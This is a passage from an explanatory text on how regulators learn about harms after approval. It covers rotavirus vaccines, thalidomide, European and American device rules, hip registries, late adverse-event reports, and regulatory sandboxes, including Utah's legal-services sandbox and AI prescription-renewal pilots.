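RotaShield also changed premarket testing. The two companies developing its successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial of more than 60,000 infants before licensing, and about half of the infants received a placebo. If either vaccine had been as risky as RotaShield, there would have been three to six extra cases of intussusception among 30,000 vaccinated infants. Most would have occurred in the two weeks after the first dose, when fewer than one case would be expected by chance. Neither trial found an excess, and regulators licensed both vaccines.

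The evidence for running such a large trial came from RotaShield's time on the market. Without that evidence, nobody would have known to rule out a risk of one extra case in 10,000, and few companies would have paid to test 60,000 infants for a hypothetical risk.

Even these trials could not exclude a smaller risk. MDedge's *Data Suggest RotaTeq May Not Raise Risk* reported that in June 2008 a CDC scientist presented VAERS data that looked reassuring after adjustment for missing reports. A later FDA-funded study used the records of three insurers, covering more than a million doses of RotaTeq. The researchers compared cases in the 21 days after each dose with cases in the same infants during the following three weeks. Each infant served as their own control, as in the case-crossover study of rofecoxib users. But infants get older between the two periods, and intussusception becomes more common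 with age, so researchers have to correct for that.

Such studies in several countries found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants vaccinated with RotaTeq or Rotarix, according to NEJM's summary service for clinicians. In a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants, that would mean at most about two extra cases. Doctors continue to use both vaccines because the risk is much smaller than the one that led to RotaShield's withdrawal.

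### New American reporting rules in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven older ones that had cost $37 million a year to run. It began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products, and the agency planned to add devices, foods, supplements and tobacco by the end of May. The FDA now publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly, so outside researchers can spot a cluster sooner. But anyone can also more easily publicise a rising count before a doctor has read the reports behind it.

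The Department of Health and Human Services went further on 8 October 2026. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, describes a package led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom she calls a vaccine sceptic. It includes a National Institutes of Health clinic for people who say a vaccine harmed them and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries. The department also wants electronic health records to capture suspected injuries, and people will be able to file a VAERS report from a phone.

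Jake Scott, a physician, objected in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that the payments and the clinic would both collect claims of injury without verifying them, so recorded injuries would rise whether or not real ones did. The swine flu campaign supports his point that recorded injuries can rise without an increase in real ones. VAERS captured almost six times as large a share of anaphylaxis cases after the swine flu vaccine as after ordinary flu vaccines. A similar jump in reporting in 2027 could easily be mistaken for a sudden increase in harm.

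Under-reporting is still a problem. If VAERS had received half the RotaShield cases as they happened, instead of a tenth, the CDC would probably have acted months earlier. More reports would help if officials keep funding studies that check them against illness in unvaccinated people, as they did in 1999. The change to electronic records could be the most valuable part of the plan if hospitals also record the same illnesses in unvaccinated patients.

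## The same product under two regimes: thalidomide and medical devices

When a firm sells a product in one country while officials in another are still asking for evidence, researchers can sometimes compare the two regulators. The best-known case is thalidomide, which the West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in 1957 and which the FDA never approved for that use.

### How doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects

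Grünenthal knew very little about thalidomide when it launched the drug. According to Botting's *The History of Thalidomide*, first published in 2002, the firm's scientists gave mice enormous doses without killing them and concluded that the drug was virtually non-toxic, but they never measured how much of it reached the blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so the mice had probably absorbed little. The scientists did not test it on pregnant animals. West Germany had no effective drug law at the time, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and Grünenthal sold the pills without prescription under the name Contergan, claiming they were completely harmless. Doctors soon found that they also relieved morning sickness.

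Nerve damage was the first hazard to attract attention. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal about three patients with nerve damage after a year on Contergan. The firm replied that it had heard of no such effects, although doctors and pharmacists had been sending it complaints about cold, tingling hands and feet since April. By the end of May 1961 doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases to the drug.

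The birth defects took longer to explain, although the first affected baby was born in December 1956, before Contergan was on sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had received free tablets for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a child with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the limbs are missing or very short, and could find no similar case in the German literature. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide. In September 1960 two doctors presented two severely malformed children born on consecutive days in the same small town, but nobody yet knew what the mothers had in common.

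Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, suspected a single cause. He asked one affected family about new drugs, and their list of ten did not include Contergan. Another paediatrician, Weicker, had collected 20 cases by August 1961 and found Contergan in five, but dropped the idea for a reason related to the United States. In November Lenz visited two more families, and both mothers had taken the drug. Weicker rechecked his files at Lenz's suggestion and found 34 mothers who had used it. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, and the firm withdrew Contergan later that month.

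William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had made the connection five months earlier. In five weeks he delivered three babies with similar limb defects at a Sydney hospital where he had never seen such a defect before, and the only drug common to the case notes was the local brand of thalidomide. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June 1961. McBride told the distributor's Australian staff, but his warning reached its London office only on 21 November.

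He had some advantages over the Germans, since all three mothers had given birth in one hospital that kept records of what it prescribed. In Germany, the harm appeared in babies months after their mothers took thalidomide, and some mothers had taken it without knowing because the labels of mixtures did not always name it. The drug caused damage only when taken between about the 20th and 36th days after conception, so women who took it later had healthy babies, which made the link look false. Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, still doubted the link in April 1962, but the end of the epidemic some months after the drug's withdrawal persuaded him.

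### The numbers harmed

*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with injuries. Up to 40% of those severely affected died in infancy, and nobody counted the miscarriages. The British and East German entries below come from the encyclopaedia article *Thalidomide scandal*.

| Country | How people obtained thalidomide | Affected children |
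|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On sale from 1957, at first without prescription | About 5,000 |
| Britain | On prescription from 1958 | About 2,000 |
| Canada | On prescription from April 1961, after official review | More than 100 |
| United States | Never approved, but doctors gave out free samples | About 17 known |
| East Germany | Officials refused it | None known |

American women were having more than four times as many babies each year as West German women, so one year of sales at German levels could have injured several thousand American children.

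### Fourteen months at the FDA

American law had required proof of safety since 1938, but a drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. In reminiscences published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey recalled receiving the thalidomide application from Merrell, an American firm, in September 1960, a month after she joined the agency. She said her superiors gave it to her because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

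Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found faults in Merrell's application. Many of the doctors' reports it included were closer to testimonials than to studies, and the pharmacologist asked whether the drug had seemed safe in animals only because they did not absorb it. The FDA rejected the application as incomplete. Merrell resubmitted it several times, and the reviewers found it inadequate each time.

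Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four patients with nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. British packs had carried a warning about this since the previous September, but nobody had told the FDA. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus, and she asked what Merrell knew about its use in pregnancy. The firm had one study, of women in late pregnancy, which could not have detected the harm because thalidomide injures the fetus much earlier.

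Murray answered that so many people had taken the drug in Europe that any problem in pregnancy would have come to light. Several thousand affected children had already been born by then, but their doctors had not connected their condition with the drug. Meanwhile, in Germany, Weicker made a similar mistake about the United States. Someone had wrongly told him that thalidomide was widely used there, and because there was no epidemic of limb defects, he concluded that the drug could not be the cause. Both men treated the lack of reported harm in another country as evidence of safety without knowing the reason for it.

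### How much the FDA owed to foreign patients

Kelsey based her first refusal only on her own reading of a poor application. Her later refusals relied partly on reports of nerve damage in British patients, and reports of malformed babies in Germany and Australia ended Merrell's attempt to win approval. She admitted that the news about the babies greatly surprised her, because her objections had been theoretical. If no country had sold thalidomide, Merrell might well have won approval in 1961. The company was willing to put warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and the FDA had accepted similar disclaimers for other drugs. A pregnancy warning would have done little to protect women who took the drug before they knew they were pregnant.

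Canada is an example of how easily this could have happened. Its officials also reviewed new drugs before sale, but they let Merrell start selling thalidomide in April 1961. The drug stayed on sale until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal.

American control also had a large gap, because a firm could distribute an experimental drug almost as it liked before approval. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, of whom the FDA knew of 37. Botting puts the number of patients at about 20,000. When Grünenthal withdrew the drug, Merrell wrote to those 37 doctors. The FDA asked for the full list of doctors only in April 1962, after Helen Taussig, a heart specialist, came back from Germany with photographs of affected children. Most Americans first heard of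 the danger from a newspaper in July. The FDA eventually traced about 17 affected births, and in roughly half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. So some of the harm in the United States came from trials that no official had approved, even though the country had refused thalidomide. The 1962 law and the rules that followed made firms submit their evidence before testing a drug on people and get patients' consent.

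### Tests that could have shown the danger

Testing thalidomide for harm to the fetus was simple. In November 1961 George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, began giving the drug to pregnant rabbits, and by April 1962 he had published results that included young with shortened front legs. Researchers developing the tranquilliser meprobamate had already mated treated rats and examined the offspring, in work published in 1954, three years before thalidomide went on sale as Contergan. Botting concludes that the testing recommended in Britain after the disaster, in rabbits and in rats or mice, would certainly have caught thalidomide.

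That conclusion relies partly on hindsight, because the people who designed those tests already knew that rabbits were sensitive. A firm that copied the meprobamate study would have used rats. Thalidomide kills rat fetuses more often than it deforms them, so the firm would have seen smaller litters and might not have worried. Mice are even less sensitive. Vargesson considers it unclear whether the disaster was preventable, given the testing standards of the 1950s. But measuring the drug in the animals' blood would have been simple, and would at least have shown that the huge safe doses meant little. Somers found this out when a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, proved highly toxic to mice.

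Detecting the harm in humans would also have required surprisingly little evidence. McBride reported severe multiple abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy. At that rate, the chance that 14 exposed babies would all be unaffected is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. His percentage came from very few births, but even if the true risk was only 5%, records of 59 pregnancies would have had about a 95% chance of including an affected baby, and a single case of phocomelia would have alarmed any obstetrician. A trial on pregnant women would have been unethical, but thousands had already taken the drug by 1960, and Grünenthal or Merrell could have asked obstetricians for the outcomes. Kelsey's office did ask Merrell for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy, but never received any.

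Thalidomide's harm was therefore very common among the people at risk, unlike the clots after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which no practical trial could have found. It took about four years of open sale to discover because nobody was collecting data on the relevant births.

### European certificates and American approvals

For medical devices, Europe has usually been more permissive than the United States. To sell a high-risk implant anywhere in the European market, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that the maker chooses and pays. The traditional test was whether the device was likely to be safe and performed as its maker intended. American law also requires evidence that a high-risk device is effective, which often means a large randomised trial. For many lower-risk devices, the American route, known as 510(k), requires the maker to show only that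 the device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one.

One regulator told Cohen (2011), who investigated European device rules for the *BMJ*, that it relied on incident reports, so government oversight began once a device was in use. The evidence behind a certificate was also hard to obtain. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body refused to share clinical data as "commercially sensitive".

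*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices in Europe* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) covers 27 newly certified heart and blood-vessel devices. Only seven had American approval, which came three to seven years after the European certificate. The European Union adopted stricter rules in 2017 and began applying them in 2021, but makers of many older devices have until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

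### Do devices sold first in Europe cause more trouble?

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European certificates between 2005 and 2010. They searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and size of company, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because so few of the US-first devices had an alert or recall.

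Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 129 reached the United States later and 103 had not reached it. The adjusted model treated the 103 separately, so they don't explain the whole difference. But a device could count as Europe-first with a very short lead, which is little evidence of how well it had been tested. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the median gap for devices sold in both places was one month when the maker used the 510(k) route and 36 months when the FDA required a full new approval.

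Other differences could matter too. Companies choose where to launch, and those with weak evidence or an especially novel design have more reason to start in Europe. A device sold in the United States for some years before reaching Europe may already have had its early faults corrected. Hwang and colleagues also counted alerts per device, not per patient, so a rare fault in a widely used implant counts the same as a common fault in a little-used one.

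More alerts may also mean better detection. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, cites a study of British device recalls in which makers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. The regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year, so the twelvefold rise presumably came from a change in how makers reported problems. The researchers also asked the makers of 192 recalled devices for clinical data and other details, and four supplied them.

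Detection bias probably doesn't explain the result of Hwang and colleagues, though, because it should mostly push the result the other way. A device sold only in Europe cannot fail in an American hospital, and the FDA was more open about safety problems than European regulators were. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that devices approved on less evidence had more faults left to find. It doesn't show how many patients those faults hurt, or whether European surgeons found a given fault sooner than an American trial would have.

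### Europeans learning from American trials

Stents, the small mesh tubes that hold a heart artery open, allow a more direct test of who learned from whom. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly records of the stents that hospitals in Europe and the United States implanted from 2004 to 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11, and stents that reached both markets were available in Europe ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents available solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of the FDA-approved ones, and their trials averaged 280 patients, compared with 1,313.

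Grennan and Town reasoned that doctors' use of a stent should become steadier as they learn how good it is. In Europe, stents that were in American trials at the time showed smaller month-to-month swings in use, and their average use rose. Stents without an American trial showed neither change, however long European doctors had been implanting them. Grennan and Town estimate that doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, a result they find unsurprising because nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's later outcomes.

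Unlike with thalidomide, American patients bore the burden, by volunteering for trials and waiting longer for new stents, and European patients benefited from the results. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had cut its testing to European levels, the value Europeans got from stents would have fallen by 6.4%. Their measure reflects doctors' opinions of how well a stent works, not whether rare and dangerous failures are detected. Still, the estimate suggests that doctors can learn very little from years of use in many hospitals if nobody records the outcomes.

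### Hip implants and national registries

Hip surgeons in some countries did record outcomes. Sweden, Australia, and England and Wales keep joint registries, which log each hip replacement, the implant model and any later operation to replace the implant. This later operation, called a revision, is a crude but reliable sign that the implant has failed.

The registries' best-known discovery concerned artificial hips in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Engineers expected these to wear slowly and suit younger, more active patients, but in some designs metal debris damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling one such system, the ASR, outside the United States in 2003. The FDA never approved the version that resurfaced the patient's own hip bone, but in 2005 it cleared the full-replacement version, which had a similar metal socket, through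 the 510(k) route without a clinical trial.

Australia's registry reported in 2007 that surgeons were revising the resurfacing version of DePuy's ASR hip unusually often. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009, citing falling sales, and kept selling it elsewhere. The FDA had told the company in August 2009 that it would not approve the resurfacing version on the evidence submitted, but such letters were confidential, so surgeons implanting it abroad did not learn of the refusal. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% of resurfacing patients and 13% of those with the full replacement had needed a revision within five years. A common British standard for a good implant was no more than 10% in ten years. Surgeons had put ASR hips into about 93,000 people.

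By 2010 the FDA also had several hundred complaints about the ASR but, as with most drug reports, it had no figure for how many patients had been exposed. Individual surgeons would also have struggled to detect a problem. Suppose a surgeon implants 40 of a new hip, and 12% need revision within five years, where 3% would be normal. The surgeon sees about five failures instead of one, spread over several years, and can easily blame the patients' weight or the angle of the socket. A registry that combines a few thousand such operations would show a fourfold excess too large to attribute to chance.

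Registries are still slow. The Australian signal came four years after the first sales, because hips take time to fail, and the recall came three years after that. Surgeons in the United States, which had no national registry at the time, kept implanting the full replacement after the Australian figures were public. In 2012 Smith, Dieppe and colleagues used the registry for England and Wales to examine metal-on-metal hips of all makes. Among younger women, about 6% of those with a large metal-on-metal joint needed a revision within five years, compared with under 2% of those with a small metal ball in a plastic socket. In 2016 the FDA ended the 510(k) route for metal-on-metal hips and required full approval, and makers stopped selling the full replacements there.

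According to the 2025 commentary *From Registry to Reality*, U.S. oversight of medical devices relies increasingly on registries, but manufacturers still produce data on patient outcomes for only a small minority of devices.

### Late reports and hidden ones

For most devices, the FDA depends on reports, and manufacturers supply most of them. For about two decades, the agency let some makers report well-known problems in bulk summaries that did not appear in its public database. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that the public database had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public files. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than the FDA's full records indicated. The agency closed the programme in 2019 and released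 records of some 5.7 million incidents.

Reports that do reach the public database often arrive late. Makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked the dates on more than 4.4 million first reports that makers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% were late, and over two-thirds of those came more than six months after the maker learned of the event. Another 15% or so had missing or impossible dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

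Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025). Some of those reports may have come from firms clearing a backlog, which is better than never reporting, but a backlog filed all at once looks like a sudden outbreak. Someone searching the database six months after a run of failures would also be missing about one in eleven of the reports that manufacturers eventually filed, and many more if the device came from one of the slow firms.

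BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial published with the study. The editorial accepts that the database could be a useful supplement if makers fixed these problems, but it mainly recommends active surveillance with data from routine care, so that detecting a faulty device would no longer depend on how promptly its maker reports problems.

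## Regulatory sandboxes: what their evaluations measured

European doctors learned little about stents from years of use because nobody recorded what happened to each patient. A regulatory sandbox should avoid that problem. The regulator relaxes certain rules for selected firms for a limited time and monitors them. The firms serve real customers, whom the regulator can count, and they want its approval to continue afterwards. Sandboxes should therefore produce safety knowledge quickly if the regulator makes someone look for harm. Most evaluations, however, have measured how much money the firms raised and how many were still trading.

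### From application to exit

In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the sandbox that most others copied. By late 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries.

The FCA asked firms applying to its sandbox to show that their idea was new and would benefit consumers, and that they needed the sandbox and were ready to test. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran a test. Some regulators also consider the purpose of the rule a firm wants waived. Utah's sandbox is open to businesses in general, and the Utah Code gives the agency responsible for a rule 30 days to describe any likely and significant harm the rule prevents and to recommend admitting or refusing the firm.

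The regulator then grants some relief. The FCA could modify one of its own rules, issue a restricted licence or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. Other laws still apply. In return the firm accepts limits, typically a cap on customers and an end date, which in Britain was usually about six months away.

During the test, the firm reports to the regulator. Utah Code's *Record keeping and reporting requirements* (2024) requires quarterly reports covering consumer complaints, and a firm that stops early must explain what it did to prevent harm to consumers. At the end, the firm applies for an ordinary licence, asks for a permanent rule change, or gives up.

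Regulatory sandboxes are often just small-scale post-market oversight, because regulators have mostly relied on firms' own reports and customer complaints to learn about harms. Sandboxes somewhat resemble early drug trials, but trial staff ask every participant about harms.

### Utah's experiment with legal services

American states generally bar non-lawyers from practising law and from owning law firms or sharing their fees. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox in which it would waive either rule, hoping to help people who could not afford a lawyer. According to LawNext, at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of high-volume cases such as eviction and debt collection.

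The official evaluator of Utah's legal sandbox is IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports IAALS's findings up to February 2025, but its figures on services stop in January 2024. Stanford Law School published separate studies in 2022 and 2025. Both groups have ties to the sandbox. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* acknowledges that Utah based the sandbox largely on a model IAALS published in 2019. Lucy Ricca co-wrote that model, was the first director of the office that runs the sandbox, and then co-wrote both Stanford studies. The editor's note to an article by Ricca and Ambrose discloses that she still sat on one of the office's committees when the first study appeared.

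To enter, a company described its service, did its own assessment of the risk to consumers, and submitted its owners and backers to background checks. A volunteer committee voted on each application, and the court made the final decision. By January 2024 the court had authorised 51 of 105 applicants.

The office sorted companies into levels by how much lawyers were involved. It first called these levels of risk, then renamed them levels of innovation because "risk" sounded negative. At the low level, lawyers did the legal work and only the ownership or fee arrangement was unusual. At the moderate level, a lay adviser or software did the work under a lawyer's oversight. At the high level, lawyers had little or no involvement.

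Only one company received authorisation at the high level, and it withdrew without serving anyone. By January 2024, lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved had delivered 79% of the services. Opponents had mainly worried about legal advice from people and programs that were not lawyers. The sandbox produced limited evidence about such advice when it was supervised and no evidence about it when it was unsupervised.

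### What companies reported, and who could complain

Companies told the office when each service started and ended, what the client had asked for and received, the area of law, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. Moderate-level companies reported monthly and low-level ones quarterly. Some companies found the requirements unclear, and one said meeting them was the hardest part of participating. The office published monthly summaries. Cornett and colleagues could extract counts of services and complaints from them, but not legal outcomes.

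Clients could complain directly to the office through the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* if they believed they had suffered one of three harms: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a failure to exercise their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or the purchase of a service they did not need. According to the form, the office doesn't help resolve complaints, so a client has little to gain by filling it in.

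Many harms could never reach the office this way. Someone who loses a right because they didn't know they had it may still not know. People other than the client, such as the other parent in a custody case, are not entitled to use the form. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category of service for most of the first 18 months of published rankings, and a badly drafted will usually causes trouble only after the client has died.

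### Three audits

The office could also look for bad work without waiting for a complaint, through a service quality audit that Cornett and colleagues describe. The company gathers 20 client files and removes the clients' names. The office then removes the company's identity and sends the files to two Utah lawyers who know that area of law, and each reviews them independently. The company pays $2,000, all of which goes to the auditors.

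An audit by lawyers is a much better test than a complaint form, because a lawyer can recognise errors that the client cannot. But auditors had completed only three audits by January 2024, all of moderate-level companies. They found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. If each audit covered 20 files, the lawyers reviewed 60 of about 76,000 services. By the rule of three, finding no such harm in 60 files is consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 20. Each company also assembles its own files, so it could leave out the ones it is worried about unless somebody checks the selection.

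Audits were rare partly because the rules required them only for high-level companies, and no high-level company was operating. The court could also order an audit of a moderate-level company. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation said in its *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) that the audits it had budgeted for had not happened because companies had not yet completed enough services. It later suspended all audits until the court told it to resume in September 2024.

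### From one complaint in 1,000 to one in 5,400

Complaints are therefore most of the evidence. Early on, IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* reported one complaint per 1,000 services. The 2022 Stanford study, as reported by LawNext, found one per 2,123 services up to June 2022. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reported that this rate was based on eleven complaints, six about possible harm and the rest about matters such as a provider's tone. By January 2024 there had been 14 complaints, nine of them about harm.

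| Data up to | Services delivered | Complaints | About harm | Services per complaint, since launch | Services per complaint, since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 3,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| June 2022 | About 23,400 | 11 | 6 | 2,123 | About 2,500 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 14 | 9 | 5,444 | About 17,600 |

(The first two service totals and the three complaints in July 2021 follow from the published rates.)

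Complaints fell more sharply than the rates since launch suggest. At the June 2022 rate, the next 53,000 services would have produced about 25 complaints, but they produced three. Chance is a poor explanation for a drop that large. The fall in complaints about harm is less clear-cut, with six in the first 23,400 services and three in the next 53,000.

Some of the published improvement comes from a change in which complaints were counted. Stanford's figure for June 2022 was one complaint per 2,123 services, and the office reported less than one per 4,800 for the period up to September. The office counted only the six complaints about harm. On the same basis, the June figure was one per 3,892.

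Even the total of 14 is doubtful. Cornett and colleagues give a rate of one complaint per 4,011 services, taken from the office's report for January 2024, but at that rate 76,216 services would mean 19 complaints. By April 2025, according to LawNext's account of the second Stanford study, there had been 20 complaints, or one for every 5,869 services, which implies about 117,000 services. If the earlier count was 14, six complaints arrived in the last 41,000 services and complaints had become more frequent again, but if it was 19, only one arrived.

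### Did the service improve, or did people stop reporting?

Service may well have improved. The office asked companies to explain complaints about harm and could suspend or terminate those that did not fix the problem. The companies that left may also have been the weaker ones.

The mix of work also changed. In September 2022, legal help for members of the military and veterans entered the published rankings in second place, immigration work appeared in them for the first time, and end-of-life planning dropped to fourth. Applications for benefits or visas can take many months to decide, so a client whose form was wrong might not have known it when the office counted complaints. As with drugs, people may report the most problems when a scheme is new and in the news, then lose interest.

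The rate of harm is very uncertain because nobody knows what share of harms clients reported. The nine complaints in 76,216 services amount to about one in 8,500. If clients reported legal harm as often as doctors report drug reactions, about 6% of the time, there were 150 cases, or about one in 500 services. If they reported only 1%, the share once estimated for supplements, there were 900, or about one in 85. Clients who never discover a legal error would lower the reported share further.

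There is also no background complaint rate to compare with. The 2022 Stanford study concluded that the authorised companies did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers do. But Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for traditional legal services, and people complain about lawyers through different channels with different consequences. For many clients, the most useful comparison is with having no lawyer, since that was often the alternative. Researchers could make this comparison from court records for some kinds of case, for example by checking how often sandbox clients facing eviction lost by default compared with similar tenants who had no help.

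To learn whether the work was getting better, the office would need a measure of errors that does not depend on clients noticing them, and its audit already provided one. If auditors read a random sample of files from the same kinds of service every year, a falling error rate would mean better work, while a steady error rate and falling complaints would mean weaker reporting. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 2% reliably, auditors would need roughly 1,100 files from each period. At the sandbox's price of $100 a file, that is about $110,000 a period, a lot for an understaffed office that relied on volunteers, but little compared with the cost of a drug trial.

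In March 2023, responding to criticism that waiting for complaints was too passive, the court acknowledged that there was "very little data" on whether and how the reforms were benefiting consumers. It ordered companies to survey every client, asking at a minimum how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale of 0 to 10, and how they had benefited from it. The first question would pick up strong dissatisfaction, but neither covers whether anything went wrong.

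The office's last monthly report covered January 2024. In early 2025 it replaced the report archive on its website with a single table. When a company leaves, the office also replaces the company's authorisation papers with a termination order, which leaves outsiders less information for studying departures.

Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) counts 39 companies in Utah's sandbox in 2022 and 11 in April 2025. The court had decided to keep only companies that served Utahns with poor access to legal help, and complained that low-level companies were taking up too much of the office's time. LawNext also reports pressure from legislators and personal injury lawyers. Evidence of harm was not the main reason for the decline. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) still describes consumer harm as minimal. That fairly summarizes the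 complaints, but with three audits the sandbox could hardly have detected more harm unless it was very common.

No company can graduate from the sandbox yet. One that performs well can get an annual licence with lighter reporting, but only until the pilot ends in August 2027, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* page. A committee that the court set up after a March 2025 proposal has been evaluating the sandbox critically, and its chairs sent an interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026) in February.

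### Checking the product's answers

Regulators can find hazards faster if someone who knows the right answer checks what the product does. Two medical AI sandboxes work partly this way.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock in 2024 and chose five technologies for its pilot that December. One drafted summaries of radiology reports, and the worry was that it would invent findings. Another predicted which patients with chronic lung disease were likely to deteriorate, and the MHRA wanted to know how the tool should explain its predictions to doctors. A third was designed to detect declines in an AI tool's accuracy after a hospital had installed it. A second group followed in 2025.

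Taking part in the Airlock does not count as approval. Much of the work used simulations or existing data, so testers could compare the software's output with a known correct answer, and a mistake would not change a patient's treatment. The MHRA's reports on the pilot mainly cover how to test such products, for instance how to look for invented text, and don't estimate how many patients a product would harm. These methods are useful to the next firm and regulator, but the Airlock, like other premarket tests, can miss rare failures and ones nobody thought to test for.

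Utah is testing AI prescription renewals with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree not to enforce particular laws against a company that accepts safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes the office's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI may renew existing prescriptions for 192 low-risk drugs for one year. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription, and privacy and security laws still apply.

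Under the terms announced in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's review. If the doctors find no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate for that class is probably below 1.2%. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would have only a 22% chance of appearing among them. If doctors found no errors in 5,000 reviews pooled across 20 classes, the overall error rate would probably be below about 1 in 1,700, though a fault confined to one class could still go unnoticed.

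A doctor checking the AI's decisions may be inclined to agree after seeing that it has already approved a renewal, and can't catch a problem that the patient never mentioned. A stricter design would mix the AI's decisions with renewals by human doctors and hide which was which. This would also measure the background rate of careless renewals, since doctors make them at times too.

Before the trial, the company had published a comparison in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but about four. This comparison is only indirect evidence about renewals, where the main danger is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or other drugs.

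Utah's AI office negotiates reporting terms separately with each company, as its staff explained to a court committee in January 2026 (Utah Supreme Court, *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Reports on ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot for high-school students, concentrate on whether its safeguards work. Complaints go to the state's consumer protection office, and the AI office, which had five full-time staff, can end an agreement if a company breaks its terms. Separate terms let the office ask each company about the harms its product is most likely to cause, but they make products harder to compare.

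### Money raised, and borrowed credibility

Studies of the FCA's sandbox, the best-studied one, measured business outcomes. In 2017 the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that had finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had attracted investment during or after their tests. In 2019 it reported that 80% of the firms that had tested were still operating, and that sandbox firms got through authorisation faster than others.

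In a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues compared firms before and after they entered the sandbox with firms that had not entered. After entry, a firm's chance of raising capital rose by about half, and the amount it raised grew by about 15% over the following two years. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors usually know least about. So the sandbox probably gave investors information, or at least confidence.

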